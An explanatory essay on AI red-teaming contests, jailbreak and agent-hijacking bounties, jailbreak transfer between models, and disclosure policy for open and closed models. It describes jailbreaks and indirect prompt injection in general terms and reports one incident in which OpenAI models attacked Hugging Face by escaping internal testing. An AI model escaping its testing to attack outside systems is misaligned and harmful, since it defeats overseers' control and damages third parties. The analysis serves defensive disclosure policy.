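Gray Swan AI, which runs adversarial testing contests, has held two large ones with backing from Britain's AI Security Institute and several developers. Both tested AI agents, which use tools such as email on a person's behalf. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, which offered $171,800 in prizes and let participants appeal to human experts from government institutes if they disagreed with the automated judges. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the second. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a smaller contest that HackerOne ran with Hack The Box, a security training company.

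| Contest | Participants | Attempts or reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2024 | 495 | 200 reports | $7,400 paid from a $10,000 prize fund |
| Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes against 22 models |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box, September 2025 | 217 active | 11 tasks | About 98% completed the first task and 34% the last |
| Gray Swan, published in March 2026 | 464 | About 272,000 attempts | 8,648 successes against 13 models |

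Plenty of people are willing to test AI models. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 attracted 339 people, who held more than 300,000 chats in about a week, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

Some attacks succeeded against every model in both Gray Swan contests. In the second, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates measure successful attacks, many of which may have exploited the same flaw. They also don't show how many flaws the developers then fixed.

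More testers also mean more work for whoever reads their reports. At DEF CON, checking each report was like a small peer review, and the judges sent most of them back at the first stage. The most common problem was that a participant had shown one bad answer rather than a pattern. The judges introduced $50 rewards for interesting single examples, but received many jailbreaks and stopped paying for them after the first day. One frustrated security engineer then gathered more systematic evidence and earned $2,350.

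Similarly, most reports to Google's bug bounties for ordinary software lead to no bug. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied 957 security bugs that 487 people reported to Google in 2023 and 2024. In July 2024, Google raised its top rewards by up to 200%. It then received about 13 more valid bugs a month, a 37% rise, though the study could not firmly establish that the rewards caused the overall increase. The effect on high-value bugs was clearer. Experienced researchers focused more on them, and a few very productive newcomers joined.

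Skill seems to be just as unevenly spread among AI testers. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. A company may not know who the best testers are until they take part, so a small, hand-picked team could leave them out.

### No fair comparison yet

No study appears to have compared what a developer's own team and a group of outsiders find when both have the same model, time and tools.

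The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 offers only rough evidence on this question. Anthropic says that government testers, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. 0DIN, which runs a bounty scheme for AI flaws, says that 11 jailbreaks from its existing catalogue worked within hours of the release. Both statements could be true, because a jailbreak can work on some requests without working across a wide range of them.

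0DIN sells security services, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such a number. Even if the count is right, the comparison may not be fair, because the two groups had different goals and nobody knows whether Anthropic's testers had already found some of the same weaknesses. A fair test would need an independent assessor to count distinct flaws and track each one until the developer fixed it.

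### What attackers can learn

Attackers have already posed as security staff to get a model's help, and they could also enter a public contest. The Gray Swan contests used simulated tools and accounts, so a hostile participant could practise attacks but had no real data to steal.

Publication is riskier because, as McGregor and colleagues acknowledge, it can give bad actors a guide to unpatched flaws. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues restricted who received the details, although almost anyone could help find the flaws. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on downloadable ones, and gave the full set only to the British and American government institutes. They gave the public the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, a downloadable Chinese model. None of those attacks had worked on a closed model.

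Many attacks that work on one model also work on others, so transfer is worth checking. In the first Gray Swan contest, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. In the second contest, some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. However, participants could adapt a successful attack for another model, so the contest may overstate how often attacks transfer unchanged.

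Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that whether a jailbreak for one model also works on another depends on how strong it is against the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Testers may therefore be able to estimate which developers need a warning before a jailbreak is published.

Because attacks can transfer between models, publishing a flaw in one company's model may expose several others, which is a reason for delay. But if the researcher tells only that company, its competitors may remain vulnerable without knowing it. Privately warning every affected developer and then publishing would deal with both problems better than permanent secrecy or an immediate post on social media.

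Tests can cause harm even when only trusted staff run them. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, detected an attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the incident as a case of models escaping internal testing.

### How well does the software comparison hold?

Supporters of openness often point to software security. Longpre told Stanford HAI that software companies once did not want to hear about bugs either, and that it took decades for hackers and companies to build a working relationship. Longpre and colleagues cite Arora and colleagues (2010), who found that public disclosure led software companies to release patches sooner.

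When it set out its policy on Fable 5, Anthropic accepted the security community's long-standing view that finding software vulnerabilities and disclosing them responsibly is a net positive, because defenders gain more from the reports than attackers do.

The effect of wider testing depends on whether defenders act on what they learn. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that AI is making software flaws cheaper to find but is not strengthening attackers to the same degree. Defenders' capacity to fix flaws therefore matters more than it used to.

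Jailbreaks are harder to repair than most software bugs. A programmer can often find the faulty line of code, change it and confirm that the bug has gone. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned in training, and no single one of them is the mistake. A company that runs its own model can still respond quickly by putting a filter around it, though the underlying weakness may remain. Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that blocks over 99% of attempts to exploit a particular weakness, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*.

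Old weaknesses can also return in a new model. If 0DIN's count is right, Fable 5 was vulnerable at launch to 11 already catalogued attacks. Programmers guard against returning bugs by keeping a test for every bug they fix and running it on each new version. AI developers can do the same with past jailbreaks, but a slightly reworded jailbreak may still work.

Models may also have too many weaknesses for repairs to make much difference. Suppose that each attempt on a model has a 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate in the second Gray Swan contest, and that attempts are independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 1,000 has a 99% chance. Fixing one flaw does little to stop such an attacker if the success rate stays the same.

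In that contest, the number of successes kept rising roughly in step with the number of attempts. Participants could reuse variations of whatever worked, so this does not prove that the number of distinct flaws is unlimited. But it suggests that developers should look for the common cause of many jailbreaks instead of paying for them one at a time. The DEF CON judges took a similar view and reserved their larger rewards for patterns of failure.

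Companies seem to value security flaws and jailbreaks differently. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI announced a new round of security testing with outside researchers and raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000. OpenAI pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biology, double the earlier amount (OpenAI, 2026).

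The usual disclosure deadlines also don't suit AI well. A 90-day delay makes sense if the company can patch the flaw in that time, but some jailbreaks exploit a basic ability of the model that will take much longer to change. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity lets assessors raise the rating when no early repair is possible. In such cases, the researcher could publish on time that the flaw exists and how serious it is, but withhold the method. This would warn the public and prevent the company from using a slow repair as an excuse for silence.

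### When anyone can download the model

A developer can release a corrected version of a downloadable model, but it cannot recall the old one or force people to replace it. Other people may have shared adapted versions that have the same flaws. No company can suspend access for people who run these models on their own computers. The criminal law and the licence terms still apply to them, but no one can enforce either without first discovering what they are doing.

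Honest testers who can download a model don't risk having their accounts suspended. They can also look inside the model and keep the exact version they tested, so that others can repeat the work. When a model runs on a company's servers, the developer may change it overnight and make an earlier result impossible to check.

Publishing a jailbreak for a downloadable model gives a skilled attacker relatively little, because they can often remove the safeguards altogether. The danger may be greater for a business that runs its customer service chatbot on the model, because someone could use the jailbreak on the chatbot before the business has heard of it.

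There may also be no one offering to handle the report. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed no bounty for model vulnerabilities at DeepSeek, whose models are free to download. A coordination centre could at least warn the sites that host copies of such models and the companies known to use them.

Downloadable models also weaken the case for keeping outsiders from testing closed ones. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) warns that attackers can use open models to prepare attacks that work on closed ones, and CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that carried over from small downloadable models to leading systems. Attackers can therefore do much of their practice where no company can see them, while a closed model's terms of service may stop an honest researcher from checking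 whether the same attack works on it.

### Which risks suit openness, and which need control?

The case for openness is stronger than the case for restriction when testers are looking for discrimination, false information or bad advice to vulnerable people. Recognising these failures takes many kinds of knowledge, and a published example is of little use to a criminal. Developers also have less reason to look for them, since an unfair answer may embarrass a company without driving away customers. Wide testing is also needed to find leaks of private data, but testers should tell the company first and keep other people's data out of the report.

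Anyone should be able to test the publicly sold version of a model for agent hijacking and most jailbreaks, because attackers already have access to it, but testers should give the working details to the affected developers before anyone else. The Gray Swan contests show that this is practical on a large scale. The same approach makes sense for testing whether a public chatbot refuses dangerous questions about biology. A researcher can report how often the safeguards failed without publishing the questions or the answers.

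Restricting who can test is better for model versions without safeguards that could give serious help with biological weapons or attacks on critical systems, because the harm from one malicious tester could outweigh the benefit from many honest ones. It is also better for tests of nuclear risks, which involve secret information, and tests for child sexual abuse material. Even in these cases, the developer should not be the only one choosing the testers.

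These judgements can go out of date. Anthropic illustrates its severity scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. Limits on testing or publication should therefore have a review date, so that they can be lifted once they no longer deny attackers an advantage.
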